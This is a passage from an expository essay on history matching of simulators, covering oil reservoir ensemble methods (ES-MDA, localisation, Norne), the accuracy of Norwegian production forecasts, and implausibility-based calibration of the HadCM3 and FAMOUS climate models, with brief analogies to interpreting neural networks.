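The search algorithm affected the forecast too. Most reservoir simulators are too slow for 159,661 runs, so Mohamed tested sixteen versions of particle swarm optimisation, with 1,300 runs each. This method repeatedly moves a group of trial parameter sets towards the best fits found so far. Some versions gave forecast ranges close to the one from the full collection, and others gave wider ranges. Mohamed compared the forecasts from only one search per version, so the ranking of the versions may be partly luck. Either way,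 the forecast range an engineer reports depends partly on how the algorithm explored the parameters.

All of this happened with only three parameters and no structural error. Improving the simulator, the usual response to a bad forecast, could not have helped because the equations were already perfect. A strict test like the one that rejected every run on the Gwy would not have helped either, since a parameter set in the wrong dip can fit well enough to pass. An account of a neural network could fail in the same way, by using the right kind of description but naming the wrong components.

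The problem is worse for real simulators. When Carter later added tiny flaws to the simulator or the data, the predictions got much worse still. Larger reservoirs also have more parameters. Wahab, whom Carter supervised, looked for the same problem in a simplified version of Midge, a reservoir simulator donated by BP that engineers had used for real decisions. It has 25,200 blocks, six wells and 72 adjustable parameters. Wahab took one version as the truth, changed one or two properties of a region at a time, and compared more than 300 variants with it over the first 4,000 days. Several matched about equally well but then gave different results between day 4,000 and day 10,000. The variant that matched best over the first period did not necessarily match best over the second.

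### When a good match does predict well

Carter overgeneralized in telling Scientific American that there would be "exactly the same situation with any model that has to be calibrated". In *Forecasting errors from history matched reservoir models* (2020), Tabassum Tinni looked for the conditions under which match quality and forecast quality go together, first in the IC Fault model and then in reservoirs whose permeability varied randomly from place to place. Each comparison used one reservoir as the truth and another as the candidate.

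The accuracy of a forecast depended heavily on water breakthrough, the moment when injected water first reaches the producing well. If breakthrough occurred within the matched period in both the true reservoir and the candidate, the forecast was generally good. The ratio of the two breakthrough times was also related to the quality of the match, and this relationship varied with how uneven the rock was.

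There is a plausible physical reason. Before breakthrough, the well produces only oil, at a rate that reflects how easily fluid moves through the reservoir as a whole. Many arrangements of good and poor rock can give the same overall rate. The time when water arrives shows how long the fastest route takes, which depends on how the good rock connects. If the history ends before then, two candidates can match every past measurement but predict different times for the water's arrival, which will change production from then on.

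An engineer can check this condition without knowing the true parameters, by comparing when water reached the well in the production record with when it reaches the well in the simulation. The check is not a guarantee, because in a layered reservoir the first water comes through the fastest layer, and its arrival time may provide little information about the oil in the slower ones. Tabassum Tinni found that the length of the forecast also mattered, and that a moderately bad match could sometimes give a good forecast. An engineer who keeps only the closest matches may therefore discard parameter sets that would have predicted well.

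The same pattern appeared in a three-dimensional reservoir with five layers, but the numbers may be specific to each case. Tabassum Tinni fitted curves to describe how quickly forecasts go from good to very poor, and an engineer would need to refit them before relying on them for another field.

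## Ensemble history matching of oil reservoirs

The IC Fault model has only three unknown numbers, so engineers could try 159,661 combinations of them. A real reservoir may have many thousands of blocks of rock, each with an unknown permeability and an unknown porosity (the share of the rock that is pore space). Gavalas, Shah and Seinfeld, in *Reservoir History Matching by Bayesian Estimation*, called estimating these properties inherently underdetermined, because the unknowns greatly outnumber the data. Engineers had commonly reduced the number of unknowns by dividing a reservoir into a few zones and treating the rock in each as uniform. This introduces its own error, since rock varies within a zone and the boundaries are more or less arbitrary.

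Random sampling is impractical with so many unknowns because hardly any draw would fit the observed data. More careful sampling methods often need at least 10,000 simulator runs, according to de Beer, Bjarkason and colleagues (2024) in *Ensemble Kalman Inversion for Geothermal Reservoir Modelling*. A single run may take hours or days, and at five hours each, 10,000 consecutive runs would take nearly six years.

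Engineers therefore work with an ensemble, typically about 100 parameter sets, which they can run in parallel. Ensemble methods adjust the parameter values to fit the observed data, whereas GLUE keeps the sampled values and changes only the weight of each set.

### How the update works

The engineer begins by drawing the ensemble from the prior, the range of rock properties that geologists consider plausible before seeing any production data. The simulator then predicts the measurements for each member. Next, the engineer calculates the covariance between every parameter and every predicted measurement. A covariance is positive if members with an unusually high value of the parameter also tend to predict an unusually high measurement. Finally, each member moves according to

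new mⱼ = mⱼ + C_MD (C_DD + C_D)⁻¹ (d*ⱼ − dⱼ)

Here mⱼ is the parameter set of member j, dⱼ is its predicted data, and d*ⱼ is the observed data with a random error added for that member. C_MD holds the covariances between parameters and predictions, C_DD holds the covariances among the predictions, and C_D holds the variances and covariances of the measurement errors. A parameter therefore changes more when the member's prediction was far off, the parameter strongly affects the prediction, or the measurement is precise.

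The simulator with parameters a and b, which outputs a + b when both inputs are 1, illustrates this update. Suppose a and b are independent, each with a prior mean of 2 and a variance of 4. The predicted sum then has a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, and its covariance with a is 4. The observed sum is 6, with an error variance of 1. The update therefore changes each member's a by 4/(8 + 1), or 0.44, of the gap between that member's prediction and the observation, and changes b by the same amount. The average gap is 2, so both means rise by 0.89.

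| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a, and of b | 2 | 2.89 |
| Variance of a, and of b | 4 | 2.22 |
| Variance of a + b | 8 | 0.89 |
| Variance of a − b | 8 | 8 |

The difference keeps its full variance because the update always shifts a and b by the same amount. This is correct, since the observation contains no information about the difference. For the storm that falls only on the upper half of the catchment, which produces an output of 2a, the updated ensemble predicts 5.8 with a standard deviation of 3. The ensemble fits the record, and its spread still shows how little the record constrains the output for that storm.

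Without the random error added to the observation, every member would move towards exactly 6, the variance of the sum would drop to 0.10, and the ensemble would look much more certain than one imprecise measurement can justify.

### Repeating the update in smaller steps

The update assumes that predictions change linearly with the parameters. That holds for a + b, but not for y = x². Suppose the members cluster around x = 2, where the predicted y is 4, and a precise measurement gives y = 9. The slope at x = 2 is 4 and the prediction is 5 too low, so the members move by 1.25 to about 3.25, which overshoots the solution at 3. A second update, with the slope recalculated, brings them to about 3.01.

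The ensemble Kalman filter, which came from oceanography, takes in measurements as they arrive and has to keep restarting the simulator. The newer ensemble smoother uses the whole production record at once. In 2013, Emerick and Reynolds introduced the ensemble smoother with multiple data assimilation (ES-MDA), which uses the same record several times. To avoid counting the evidence more than once, the engineer multiplies the error variance by a factor α at each pass and chooses the factors so that the values of 1/α add up to 1. For example, four passes could each use α = 4.

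In the example with a and b, four such passes reduce the variance of the sum from 8 to 2.67, 1.60, 1.14 and finally 0.89, which is the same result as a single full update. Four passes without the larger error variance would have reduced it to 0.24, as though the engineer had four measurements. When the simulator is nonlinear, the smaller steps help because the engineer recalculates the covariances after each one.

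An engineer using ES-MDA normally has to fix the number of passes in advance. Emerick (2018), in *Analysis of Geometric Selection of the Data-Error Covariance Inflation for ES-MDA*, notes that choosing too few means starting again. *Adaptive and accuracy-aware multiple data assimilation in a three step framework* (2026), which describes ES-MDA as widely used in reservoir engineering, instead sets the size of each step based on the ensemble's current accuracy.

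Smaller steps don't help an ensemble find a separate solution. Members that start around x = 2 will settle at 3, and the result won't show that −3 fits just as well. If they start evenly spread around zero, high and low values of x both predict a high y, so the covariance is close to zero and the members hardly move. The IC Fault model, with its three separate dips, presents a similar problem.

In theory, the method gives the correct probabilities only if the simulator is linear, the prior and the errors follow normal distributions, and the ensemble is infinitely large. De Beer and colleagues say the results are often quite accurate even when those conditions don't hold, but they know of no guarantee, and success on one reservoir doesn't ensure success on a similar one. They also warn that the final ensemble can fit the data well and still misrepresent the uncertainty.

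### Too few members

With a finite ensemble, unrelated quantities appear correlated by chance. In an ensemble of 50, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is typically about 0.14 in size, and one in twenty is larger than 0.28. The update treats these spurious correlations as real, so it adjusts rock that has no influence on a well to match that well's production, and each time narrows the spread of that rock's properties across the ensemble. In the extreme case, called ensemble collapse, all the members become nearly identical.

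To detect artefacts in history matching, Roe, Almendral Vazquez and Hanea (2016), in *Distinguishing Signal from Noise in History Matching*, added two dummy parameters that the simulator never used. They ran ES-MDA with 50 ensemble members on Reek, an invented field with 27,755 blocks. Both dummy parameters changed slightly, and these changes had to be artefacts because production data can't contain information about parameters the simulator doesn't use.

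The match to the wells was very good and showed no obvious sign of collapse. But the average standard deviation of permeability had fallen from 248 to 178, and when the researchers compared the ensemble with the true rock, its spread was too small by a factor of 1.37. They concluded that the changes to the rock were almost entirely noise. The production record amounted to only about seven independent data points, from which two properties had to be estimated in every block. Someone testing an explanation of a neural network could run the same kind of check by including a component known to play no part in the behaviour.

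The standard remedy is localisation. The engineer multiplies each covariance by a factor that falls to zero with distance, so that data from a well can change the model's rock properties only near that well. When Roe and colleagues let each well's data change only the blocks within 500 metres, the spread in those blocks became about right, and the dummy parameters kept almost all of their spread. The match remained good at every well but one. They suspected that the limit had stopped that well's data from changing the rock properties around a water injector that affected the well.

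The right distance therefore depends on how fluids move through the reservoir, which is part of what the engineer is trying to find out. *Mitigating loss of variance in ensemble data assimilation* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of localisation methods in which none fully prevented the loss of spread and some made the match worse.

Engineers can also use inflation, which artificially widens the ensemble after each update. In ES-MDA, the word also refers to the factor α, which widens the measurement errors instead. When de Beer and colleagues tried both localisation and inflation on invented geothermal reservoirs, more of the true parameter values fell within the ensemble. But a wider ensemble will usually contain more of the true values whether or not its width is right. To check the width, the researchers would have needed exact sampling, which required too much computation.

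### A wrong assumption that every member shares

Adding members would not help if they all share the same mistake. Suppose, in the example with a and b, that a hydrologist wrongly believes the two halves of the catchment respond identically, so every member has a = b. After the update, the ensemble predicts 5.9 for the storm on the upper half, with a standard deviation of 1. If the truth is a = 1 and b = 5, the output will be 2, which is four standard deviations away. The ensemble in which a and b varied separately would have missed by only 1.3 standard deviations. Inflation can't fix this, because a − b is zero in every member and stays zero when the spread between members is stretched.

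This can happen on a large scale because, without localisation or a similar change, every updated member is a mixture of the original members. If geologists have drawn every member as winding river channels but the rock formed as sand dunes, the members may converge on an arrangement of channels that matches the production history.

An obvious remedy is to include several geological scenarios. Park and Caers (2012), in *History matching under uncertain geological scenario*, treated the scenario as one more unknown, but noted that the exact methods are extremely inefficient in practice. Di Federico and Durlofsky (2025), in *3D latent diffusion models for parameterizing and history matching facies systems*, report that most studies that match simulated flow still hold the scenario fixed. They trained a neural network to generate channel systems of 524,288 blocks in which the share of mud and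 the direction and width of the channels varied. ES-MDA then narrowed the ranges of these scenario parameters and of the production forecasts in three invented cases. But all the candidates were river channels, and the researchers state that they did not try to cover environments as different as dunes or fractured carbonate rock.

Generating the rock with a neural network can also leave the ensemble with too much spread, the opposite of collapse. In *Data assimilation for subsurface flow using latent diffusion model parameterization* (2026), ES-MDA matched well rates to within about 33 barrels a day when it adjusted the blocks directly. When it could adjust only the inputs to a network that generates plausible geology, the typical error was about 90 barrels a day, and the ensemble kept too much of its original spread because the relationship between the network's inputs and the flow was too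 nonlinear. But the closer match came partly from having more parameters to adjust and no requirement that the rock look realistic.

### More data and an inaccurate simulator

Treating related errors as independent, which concentrated the weights on a few runs at the Gwy, also makes an ensemble's spread too narrow. Suppose an engineer measures a + b a hundred times. If the errors are independent, the variance of the sum falls to 0.01. But if the gauge is wrong by the same amount every time, the hundred readings give no more information than one, and the variance should remain 0.89. Assuming independence would then make the reported standard deviation more than nine times too small. Persistent errors in a simulator have the same effect when they are treated as independent.

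JPT's *Bayesian-Style History Matching* (2016) reports an experiment from Society of Petroleum Engineers paper 175121. Simulators cannot reproduce data from real fields to within the measurement error, although the usual theory assumes they can. The experiment therefore used a realistic but inaccurate simulator and compared 512 matched forecasts of cumulative oil, gas and water with a truth case. It showed that matching such a simulator to large amounts of data risks underestimating the uncertainty, so collecting more data can narrow the range of forecasts without making them more accurate.

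A similar experiment shows how severe this problem can be. In *Quantification of prediction uncertainty using imperfect subsurface models with model error estimation*, Rammay, Elsheikh and Chen (2019) invented a reservoir with 5,625 blocks, generated two years of data with 2% measurement error, and matched a coarse 25-block simulator of the same reservoir to those data. They used ES-MDA with 100 members and eight passes, and repeated the exercise with five ensembles. They then checked whether the 95% ranges contained the data from the following four years, including data from a well that opened only after the matched period.

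The ranges contained about 1% of those data and were too narrow to see on the plots. None of the five ensembles included the true permeability. Only two numbers were unknown, so the ensembles probably did not fail because they had too few members. The coarse simulator had reproduced some of the wells' history quite closely, but only with wrong parameter values.

Rammay and colleagues then allowed for discrepancy, the simulator's error. They ran both the fine and coarse simulators on 100 possible reservoirs, found the typical patterns in the differences, and used ES-MDA to estimate the strength of each pattern along with the permeability. The 95% ranges now contained 77% to 82% of the later data, up from 1% but still short of 95%.

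However, this method needs an accurate simulator to identify the inaccurate one's errors. For a real field, even the engineer's best simulator is inaccurate, in ways nobody has fully listed. *Identifiability of model discrepancy parameters in history matching* describes the prior for the simulator's error as "quite subjective" and hard to define.

### Matching the Norne field

Norne is a real oil and gas field off Norway with about 30 wells. Its operator, Statoil (now Equinor), released the data, and researchers use the field to compare methods. *History Matching Of The Norne Full Field Model* (Chen and Oliver, 2014) matches a model of the full field to the data with another iterative ensemble smoother.

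Researchers later returned to Norne and allowed for the simulator's error without needing a perfect simulator. They first made an ordinary match, used the remaining gaps between prediction and data to estimate the combined error of simulator and measurements, and then matched again with that larger, correlated error. This method is practical, but it can detect only the error left after the first match. If the first match hid a flaw by distorting the permeability, as in Rammay's experiment, the gaps will be too small to show the simulator's full error.

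Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. Etienam, Juntao and colleagues (2024), in *Reservoir History Matching of the Norne Field with Generative Exotic Priors*, trained a neural network on 100 runs of the Norne simulator to approximate it, and the network ran up to 6,000 times faster. They used it with an ensemble Kalman method to estimate permeability, porosity and how easily fluid crosses the faults. But they point out that infinitely many combinations of these properties can match the observations, and that producing many matches does not necessarily measure the uncertainty correctly. A faster simulator lets engineers use more ensemble members, which reduces spurious correlations, but it adds no information about rock that the wells never tested.

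Engineers can search directly for the range of predictions consistent with a match. *Determination of lower and upper bounds of predicted production from history-matched models* describes a search that starts from a good match and changes the parameters to maximize the field's predicted value, then to minimize it, while preserving the match. In the example with a and b, this search would find the full range from 0 to 12 for the upper-half storm. It shows how much the ambiguity matters economically, but only within one simulator's description of the reservoir.

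### How Norwegian forecasts turned out

Norway has a rare record of how accurate oil companies' forecast ranges are. Operators must send the government low, central and high production forecasts when they decide to invest in a field. In 2020, Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, in *Production Forecasting*, compared these forecasts with actual production. They could construct an 80% range for the first four years of production for 32 fields. Production fell within that range for only 10 fields (31%), and 27 produced less than the central forecast. The researchers had already removed the effect of late starts.

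The companies made these forecasts before production began, when there was no production data to match. The forecasts therefore test ensembles of reservoir simulations, where companies used them, but not history matching. Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, say that such forecasts often, but not always, rest on 100 or more versions of the subsurface. Some companies may have just put a range around one preferred case. Bratvold and colleagues also consider that some forecasters may have been deliberately optimistic to get a project approved, which no statistical method would correct.

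With a larger dataset of 71 fields, Nesvold and Bratvold found somewhat better results. Between the fourth and tenth years, about half of the outcomes fell within the 80% range. Shifting all the forecasts down to remove the average optimism hardly changed that share, because fewer outcomes fell below the range but more fell above it. The ranges were therefore too narrow as well as too high. The forecasts showed no sign of improvement over nearly three decades, even though simulation methods became much more sophisticated.

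Nesvold and Bratvold recommend using the errors of past forecasts to correct new ones, by lowering the expected early production and widening the forecast range. They also propose a baseline forecast that uses only the production histories of abandoned fields, without a simulator. Such corrections can account for errors that every member of an ensemble shares, even if nobody has identified them, provided that the new field resembles the old ones.

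## Ruling out parameter settings in the HadCM3 climate model

Ensemble methods move parameter sets towards the observed data. Another form of history matching, which also began with oil reservoirs, discards the parameter sets that cannot fit the data and keeps the rest. *Bayes linear strategies for matching hydrocarbon reservoir history* (Craig, Goldstein and colleagues, 1996) introduced the approach, and *Pressure matching for hydrocarbon reservoirs* (Craig, Goldstein and colleagues, 1997) followed with a case study. Astronomers later used it on simulators of galaxy formation, and it has become especially popular with climate scientists.

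Climate scientists use history matching to help work out why a simulator disagrees with the real climate. The fault may lie in the simulator's structure, meaning its equations and the coarseness of its grid, or only in its parameter values. A structural fault may take years of development to fix, whereas a bad parameter value only needs to be replaced with a better one. Scientists at the UK's Met Office and several universities have tried to tell the two apart in HadCM3, the Met Office Hadley Centre's third climate simulator, which models the atmosphere and the ocean together.

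### Emulators and implausibility

The scientist first chooses a range for each parameter, then runs the simulator with a few dozen to a few thousand parameter sets spread evenly over those ranges. This is far too few to search the whole space, but a detailed climate simulator may take several months to simulate a few centuries, according to *Feature calibration for computer models* (Xu, Williamson and colleagues, 2023).

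The scientist therefore uses the completed runs to train an emulator, a statistical formula that predicts the simulator's output for any other parameter set almost instantly. The emulator gives a standard deviation for each prediction. In a Gaussian process, one common kind of emulator, the standard deviation is zero where the simulator has already run and grows with distance from those points. The scientist can check the emulator by holding back some runs from training and seeing whether their outputs fall within the predicted uncertainty.

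The next step is to calculate how implausible each parameter set is:

I = |z − m| / √(emulator variance + discrepancy variance + measurement variance)

Here z is the observed value and m is the emulator's prediction. The discrepancy is the difference between the simulator and the real climate that would remain even with the best parameter set, because of missing processes or a coarse grid. Its variance represents how large the scientist expects that difference to be. The formula assumes that a best parameter set exists, although the method isn't designed to identify it.

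Suppose the observed value is 10, the emulator predicts 16, and the standard deviations are 1 for the emulator, 2 for the discrepancy and 1 for the measurement. The variances add up to 6, so the implausibility I is 6/√6, or 2.4. This is below the usual cut-off of 3, so the scientist keeps the parameter set. If the scientist had assumed a perfect simulator and left out the discrepancy, the implausibility would be 6/√2, or 4.2, and the scientist would rule the set out.

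The cut-off comes from a theorem that at least 95% of any probability distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean. If the variances are right, a single comparison will therefore discard the best parameter set at most one time in twenty. With several observations, scientists usually calculate I for each and use the largest, so one failed comparison rules out a parameter set, and the chance of a mistaken rejection rises with the number of comparisons.

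Scientists call the remaining parameter sets the "not ruled out yet" space. In each further round, called a wave, they run the simulator with new parameter sets from this space, train new emulators on those runs, and discard more. Because the new runs lie closer together, the emulators become more precise, and scientists can discard parameter sets that survived only because the earlier predictions were too uncertain. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (2026) recommends repeating this until the emulator's uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainties from the discrepancy and the measurement. In the example, a perfect emulator that still predicted 16 would raise I only to 2.7. More computing could not rule out that parameter set, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the discrepancy and the measurement.

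A parameter set that is "not ruled out yet" may be good, or the emulator's predictions for it may be too uncertain to show that it is bad. But history matching is less likely than a search to miss a separate solution. In the earlier example with y = x² and an observed y of 9, history matching over the whole range would keep the values around −3 as well as those around 3.

### A method that can return nothing

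The main alternative to history matching is probabilistic calibration, which uses Bayes' theorem to give a probability distribution over the parameters. It requires full probability distributions for the discrepancy and the measurement error, whereas history matching needs only their means and variances (Salter and Williamson, 2019, *Efficient calibration for high-dimensional computer model output using basis methods*). Probabilistic calibration also has to consider all the chosen outputs together, but a scientist using history matching can start with those that are easiest to emulate and leave the rest for a later wave, because a parameter set that fails on one output stays ruled out however well it matches the others.

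Like the formal likelihoods in the dispute over GLUE, probabilistic calibration only compares parameter sets with one another, whereas history matching can reject them all. *Quantum Bayesian Optimization for the Automatic Tuning of Lorenz-96* (2025) calls "being able to fail" the distinguishing property of history matching, though the limits of acceptability that rejected every run on the Gwy share it. History matching doesn't assign probabilities to the parameter sets it keeps, so a scientist can run them all forward to see which futures remain possible, but not how likely each one is. Salter and Williamson recommend combining the methods, because probabilistic calibration is usually more accurate once history matching has removed the bad regions.

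A search may find no acceptable parameter sets because it sampled too sparsely, so researchers should check for this before concluding that the simulator is at fault. Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, give an example in which the observations restrict each of five parameters to 5% of its range. The acceptable region is then about three ten-millionths of the parameter space, and a million random parameter sets will probably all miss it. When a search finds no acceptable sets, their method searches again much more densely.

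Comparing maps square by square can also favour the worse simulator. Xu and colleagues imagine a map of 10 by 10 squares on which an ocean current fills the bottom row. A simulator that puts the current one row too high is wrong in twenty squares, while a simulator with no current is wrong in only ten. Scientists who want the simulator to produce a current, even slightly out of place, need a measure that scores a slightly misplaced current better than a missing one.

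### The first cut on HadCM3

The HadCM3 study varied 27 parameters that control clouds, rain, sea ice, ocean mixing and other processes. Members of the public ran the simulator on their home computers through climateprediction.net. The scientists submitted 10,000 parameter sets in April 2011, and about three years later the simulations for more than 3,500 of them had completed 120 simulated years.

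*History matching for exploring and reducing climate model parameter space* (Williamson, Goldstein and colleagues, 2013) used this ensemble and only four observations to rule out 56% of the parameter space. The observations were global average surface air temperature, global average rainfall, the temperature contrast between low and high latitudes, and the size of the seasonal temperature cycle. Global average temperature ruled out most of that space, and the other three added little.

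That percentage depends on the ranges the researchers started with, since wider ranges would probably have included more bad settings to discard. They had extended the usual ranges of several parameters, and none of their observations could rule out any part of the extensions. Earlier studies that kept to the usual ranges had therefore excluded values that these data do not rule out.

Even this first round of ruling out parameter settings affected a prediction about the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north and returns cold water south at depth. Scientists expect the circulation to weaken as carbon dioxide rises. In simulations where carbon dioxide increased by 1% or 2% a year, the circulation weakened more on average in the remaining parameter space than in the original one.

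### The current around Antarctica

In September 2012, oceanographers at a workshop in Durham listed five faults in HadCM3 that they considered structural. In *Towards quantifying structural uncertainties in climate models*, Williamson, Blaker and colleagues (2013) asked whether poor tuning caused these faults instead. The first fault listed was that the Antarctic Circumpolar Current, which flows around Antarctica, is too strong in HadCM3.

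Oceanographers have measured the Antarctic Circumpolar Current between South America and Antarctica at 134 ± 15 sverdrups, where one sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water per second. Simulators generally reproduce this flow poorly. In the international comparison that informed the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, their values ranged from −6 to 336 sverdrups, and only two simulators agreed with the observations.

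Williamson, Blaker and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and removing structural biases in climate models with history matching*, define a structural error as one that no change of parameters can remove without introducing more serious errors. To test whether the strong current was such an error, they set the discrepancy variance to zero, which left no allowance for error in HadCM3 itself. They treated the 15 sverdrups as three standard deviations of measurement error, so one standard deviation was 5 sverdrups. If HadCM3 could not produce a realistic current along with realistic temperatures and rainfall, the test should have eliminated every remaining parameter set, provided the emulator was precise enough.

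| Observations used | Parameter space not ruled out |
|---|---|
| Four measures of temperature and rainfall | 44% |
| The same, plus the strength of the Antarctic current | 4.3% |
| The same, plus sea temperature in part of the North Atlantic | 0.7% |

Checking the current ruled out about nine-tenths of the remaining parameter sets, including HadCM3's standard settings. The volunteers' computers had already run some of the surviving sets, so the scientists could look at those simulations.

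Not all of these runs had a realistic current, because the emulator's uncertainty widens the range of values that pass the test. In this study, that uncertainty included the simulator's own natural variability. If the emulator's standard deviation were 10 sverdrups, for instance, the cut-off would be 3 × √(100 + 25), or about 34 sverdrups on either side of the observed value, instead of 15. Other runs fell within the observed range, and they are the evidence that HadCM3 can produce a realistic current.

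Williamson and colleagues examined one of these runs to see whether getting the current right had made something else worse. The run also placed the North Atlantic's circulating currents more realistically, brought the sea closer to its observed saltiness almost everywhere outside the Arctic, and improved the winds over the Southern Ocean. But parts of the northern oceans had become too cold, by more than 5 °C in the North Pacific and by up to 5 °C in the subtropical North Atlantic.

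They therefore added a sixth observation, the average sea temperature of a region in the subtropical North Atlantic, this time allowing an error of up to 2.5 °C. By the emulators' estimate, 0.7% of the original space could match all six observations. The researchers did not have the time or money to run more simulations in that remaining space, so nobody confirmed the estimate.

Williamson and colleagues concluded that the strong current was "not a structural error, but a calibration error". Actual runs support this for the current and the four global measures. Only the emulators support the claim that better settings could also correct the sea temperatures, and they acknowledge that correcting the temperatures might conflict with correcting the current. Another fault on the workshop's list was that the model was too salty where the Gulf Stream leaves the American coast. Both the standard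 version and the improved run had this fault, which they attributed to the coarse grid and did not expect any choice of parameters to fix.

Developers had missed the better settings because they usually tune one process at a time, changing one or two parameters that they think control it. In HadCM3, the parameters for mixing in the ocean had to change together with those for clouds. Two of the cloud parameters were the rate at which droplets turn into rain and the humidity at which clouds form. Someone who started with low values of both and changed only one would never reach the surviving region, and might wrongly conclude that they had found a structural error.

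### The forests in FAMOUS

FAMOUS is a coarser version of HadCM3 that runs about ten times faster. In *The impact of structural error on parameter constraint in a climate model*, McNeall, Williams and colleagues (2016) used 100 runs of FAMOUS, varying seven parameters that control plants and soil. They compared the simulated forest cover in the Amazon, Central Africa, South East Asia and North America with observations. With its standard settings, FAMOUS simulated forest on only about 30% of the Amazon region, half the observed share, but did well elsewhere.

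McNeall and colleagues first assumed no discrepancy and a measurement standard deviation of 0.05. About 12% of the 10,000 parameter sets they tried in the emulator survived. The standard settings were ruled out because their implausibility was 3.99 for the Amazon, although it was below 1.3 for each of the other forests. As with HadCM3, better settings seemed to be available.

But most of the remaining settings were compromises that produced too little forest in the Amazon and too much in the other regions. They passed only because the allowances for measurement and emulator error were large. They also lay near the edges of the parameter ranges, where there are fewer runs nearby and emulators are less certain.

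The researchers then reduced the measurement standard deviation to 0.01 and looked for the settings that suited each forest separately. The settings that suited the Amazon hardly overlapped with those for the other three. The best settings for the other forests gave the Amazon about half its observed cover, and the best settings for the Amazon gave the other tropical forests about 30 percentage points too much cover. McNeall and colleagues offered this as a counter-example to the study of the Antarctic current. FAMOUS had a structural error by Williamson and colleagues' definition.

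The conflict alone doesn't show which forest the model simulates wrongly. Williamson and colleagues had pointed out that the order in which scientists apply the observations partly determines what they call an error. If they match temperature first and then find no setting that gives a realistic current, they will attribute the error to the current, and vice versa. McNeall and colleagues attributed the error to the Amazon because the results for the other three forests agreed, even though two were tropical and one was northern. The results for South East Asia matched those for Central Africa on 84% of the parameter sets, but matched those for the Amazon on only 26%.

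They then repeated the history match, assuming that FAMOUS would give the Amazon about 30 percentage points too little forest even with good settings. This time they ruled out only 43% of the parameter space instead of 88%, and they did not rule out the standard settings. They could not narrow the range of any single parameter. The two most influential parameters have opposing effects, since more nitrogen in the leaves makes plants grow faster, while a higher moisture threshold makes them run short of water more often. Raising both together can therefore have little effect on the result.

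The allowance did not explain what was wrong. The trees in FAMOUS might lack the deep roots that reach water in the real Amazon, or the region's simulated climate might be too warm and dry. McNeall, Williams and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Correcting a bias in a climate model with an augmented emulator* by training an emulator that treated temperature and rainfall as adjustable inputs. When they corrected the Amazon's climate in this emulator, the forest improved. The plant parameters had apparently been adequate. Adopting the 12% of settings that survived the first test would have meant changing how leaves work worldwide to compensate for an error in one region's simulated climate.

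### Whether discrepancy can save any simulator

Researchers have to choose the size of the discrepancy, and a large enough value will keep any parameter setting from being ruled out. In the earlier example, a prediction of 40 for an observed value of 10 would survive if the discrepancy had a standard deviation of 10. McNeall and colleagues are open to this criticism because they set their allowance for the Amazon equal to the error of the standard settings, an error they had already seen.

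Xu and colleagues note that even probabilistic calibration, which tries to estimate both the parameters and the discrepancy, needs strong prior information in addition to the data to separate them. This is another case of equifinality, since the same mismatch with observations could come from poor settings in a good structure or good settings in a poor structure.

Williamson and colleagues anticipate a related objection, that a scientist would have to know the structural errors already in order to look for them. They reply that if experts can't estimate the discrepancy, the scientist can treat it as a tolerance, the amount of error the simulator's users will accept, and try several values. The result is a conditional statement that others can dispute. For example, the parameter set that predicted 16 is kept only if the tolerance has a standard deviation of at least 1.4, so a user who needs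 more accuracy would reject it.

This reply works well for the Antarctic current, because the tolerance was zero and so cannot explain why HadCM3 wasn't ruled out. For the forests, McNeall and colleagues showed how the result depended on the total allowance for error. The North American observations no longer ruled out any parameter settings once the allowance's standard deviation exceeded 0.07, and the same happened for the Amazon at about 0.15. The researchers also had reasons for their allowance besides wanting to keep the standard settings, including the agreement among the other three forests, and they later tested a possible cause of the discrepancy. Someone who proposes a mechanism for a neural network's behaviour and excuses each case that doesn't fit is also making an allowance for discrepancy, and needs similar reasons for it.

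If scientists allow for a discrepancy of 10 between a simulator and the past, they should allow for at least as much error in its forecasts, which may make the forecasts useless. Scientists who worry about misjudging one discrepancy can instead discard a parameter set only if its second- or third-highest implausibility exceeds 3. The standard settings of FAMOUS would have passed that test without any special allowance, since they failed on only one forest. However, the test would also keep a parameter set that has one real failure.

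Yang and colleagues object to tolerances for a different reason. If a simulator can't reproduce some observation, widening the tolerance until a few parameter sets pass selects the ones that come nearest to it, and these may be the ones that distort other processes to compensate. In controlled experiments with their method, tolerating structural error biased the parameters in this way. They prefer to detect the observations that the simulator can't match and leave them out of the calibration. They tried this on a version of the American atmosphere simulator CAM6, with 34 parameters and 100 initial runs, and found some parameter sets that came closer to the observations than the standard settings did on several measures.

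Excluding observations that the simulator fails to match protects inferences about its parameters, but it would also make a bad simulator look good if nobody reported the exclusions. Yang and colleagues' method identifies the excluded observations, but it can detect a structural error only when the error is larger than the combined uncertainty of the emulator and the measurements. It can therefore miss a structural error when the emulator is very uncertain.

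## Aerosol forcing, a quantity that matching past climate leaves open

Aerosol forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to particles from human activity. Scientists have to calculate it with simulators, and they can't compare the result with the real value as they can for a simulated forest or ocean current. Simulators that match the same observations can produce very different values for it.

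Aerosols are tiny particles suspended in the air. Some are natural, such as sea salt, while others form from the sulfur dioxide released by burning coal and oil. Overall they cool the planet, because they reflect sunlight and cloud droplets form on them, which makes clouds brighter. A forcing is a change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses, measured in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases have a positive forcing and aerosols from human activity have a negative one. Climate sensitivity is the warming that a given forcing eventually produces, usually stated for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

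### How strong cooling can hide high sensitivity

*A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback* (Crook and Forster, 2011) explains that the warming in a simulation depends on the forcing, the climate sensitivity and how fast the oceans take up heat. If we ignore ocean heat uptake, the warming is the sensitivity per watt multiplied by the total forcing.

Suppose greenhouse gases have added 3 watts per square metre and the planet has warmed by 1 °C. The three invented simulators below all reproduce that warming. The last column shows what each predicts if the greenhouse forcing doubles to 6 and cleaner air removes the aerosols:

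| Aerosol forcing | Total forcing | Sensitivity (°C per watt) | Past warming | Future warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1 °C | 2.4 °C |
| −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1 °C | 3.0 °C |
| −2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 °C | 6.0 °C |

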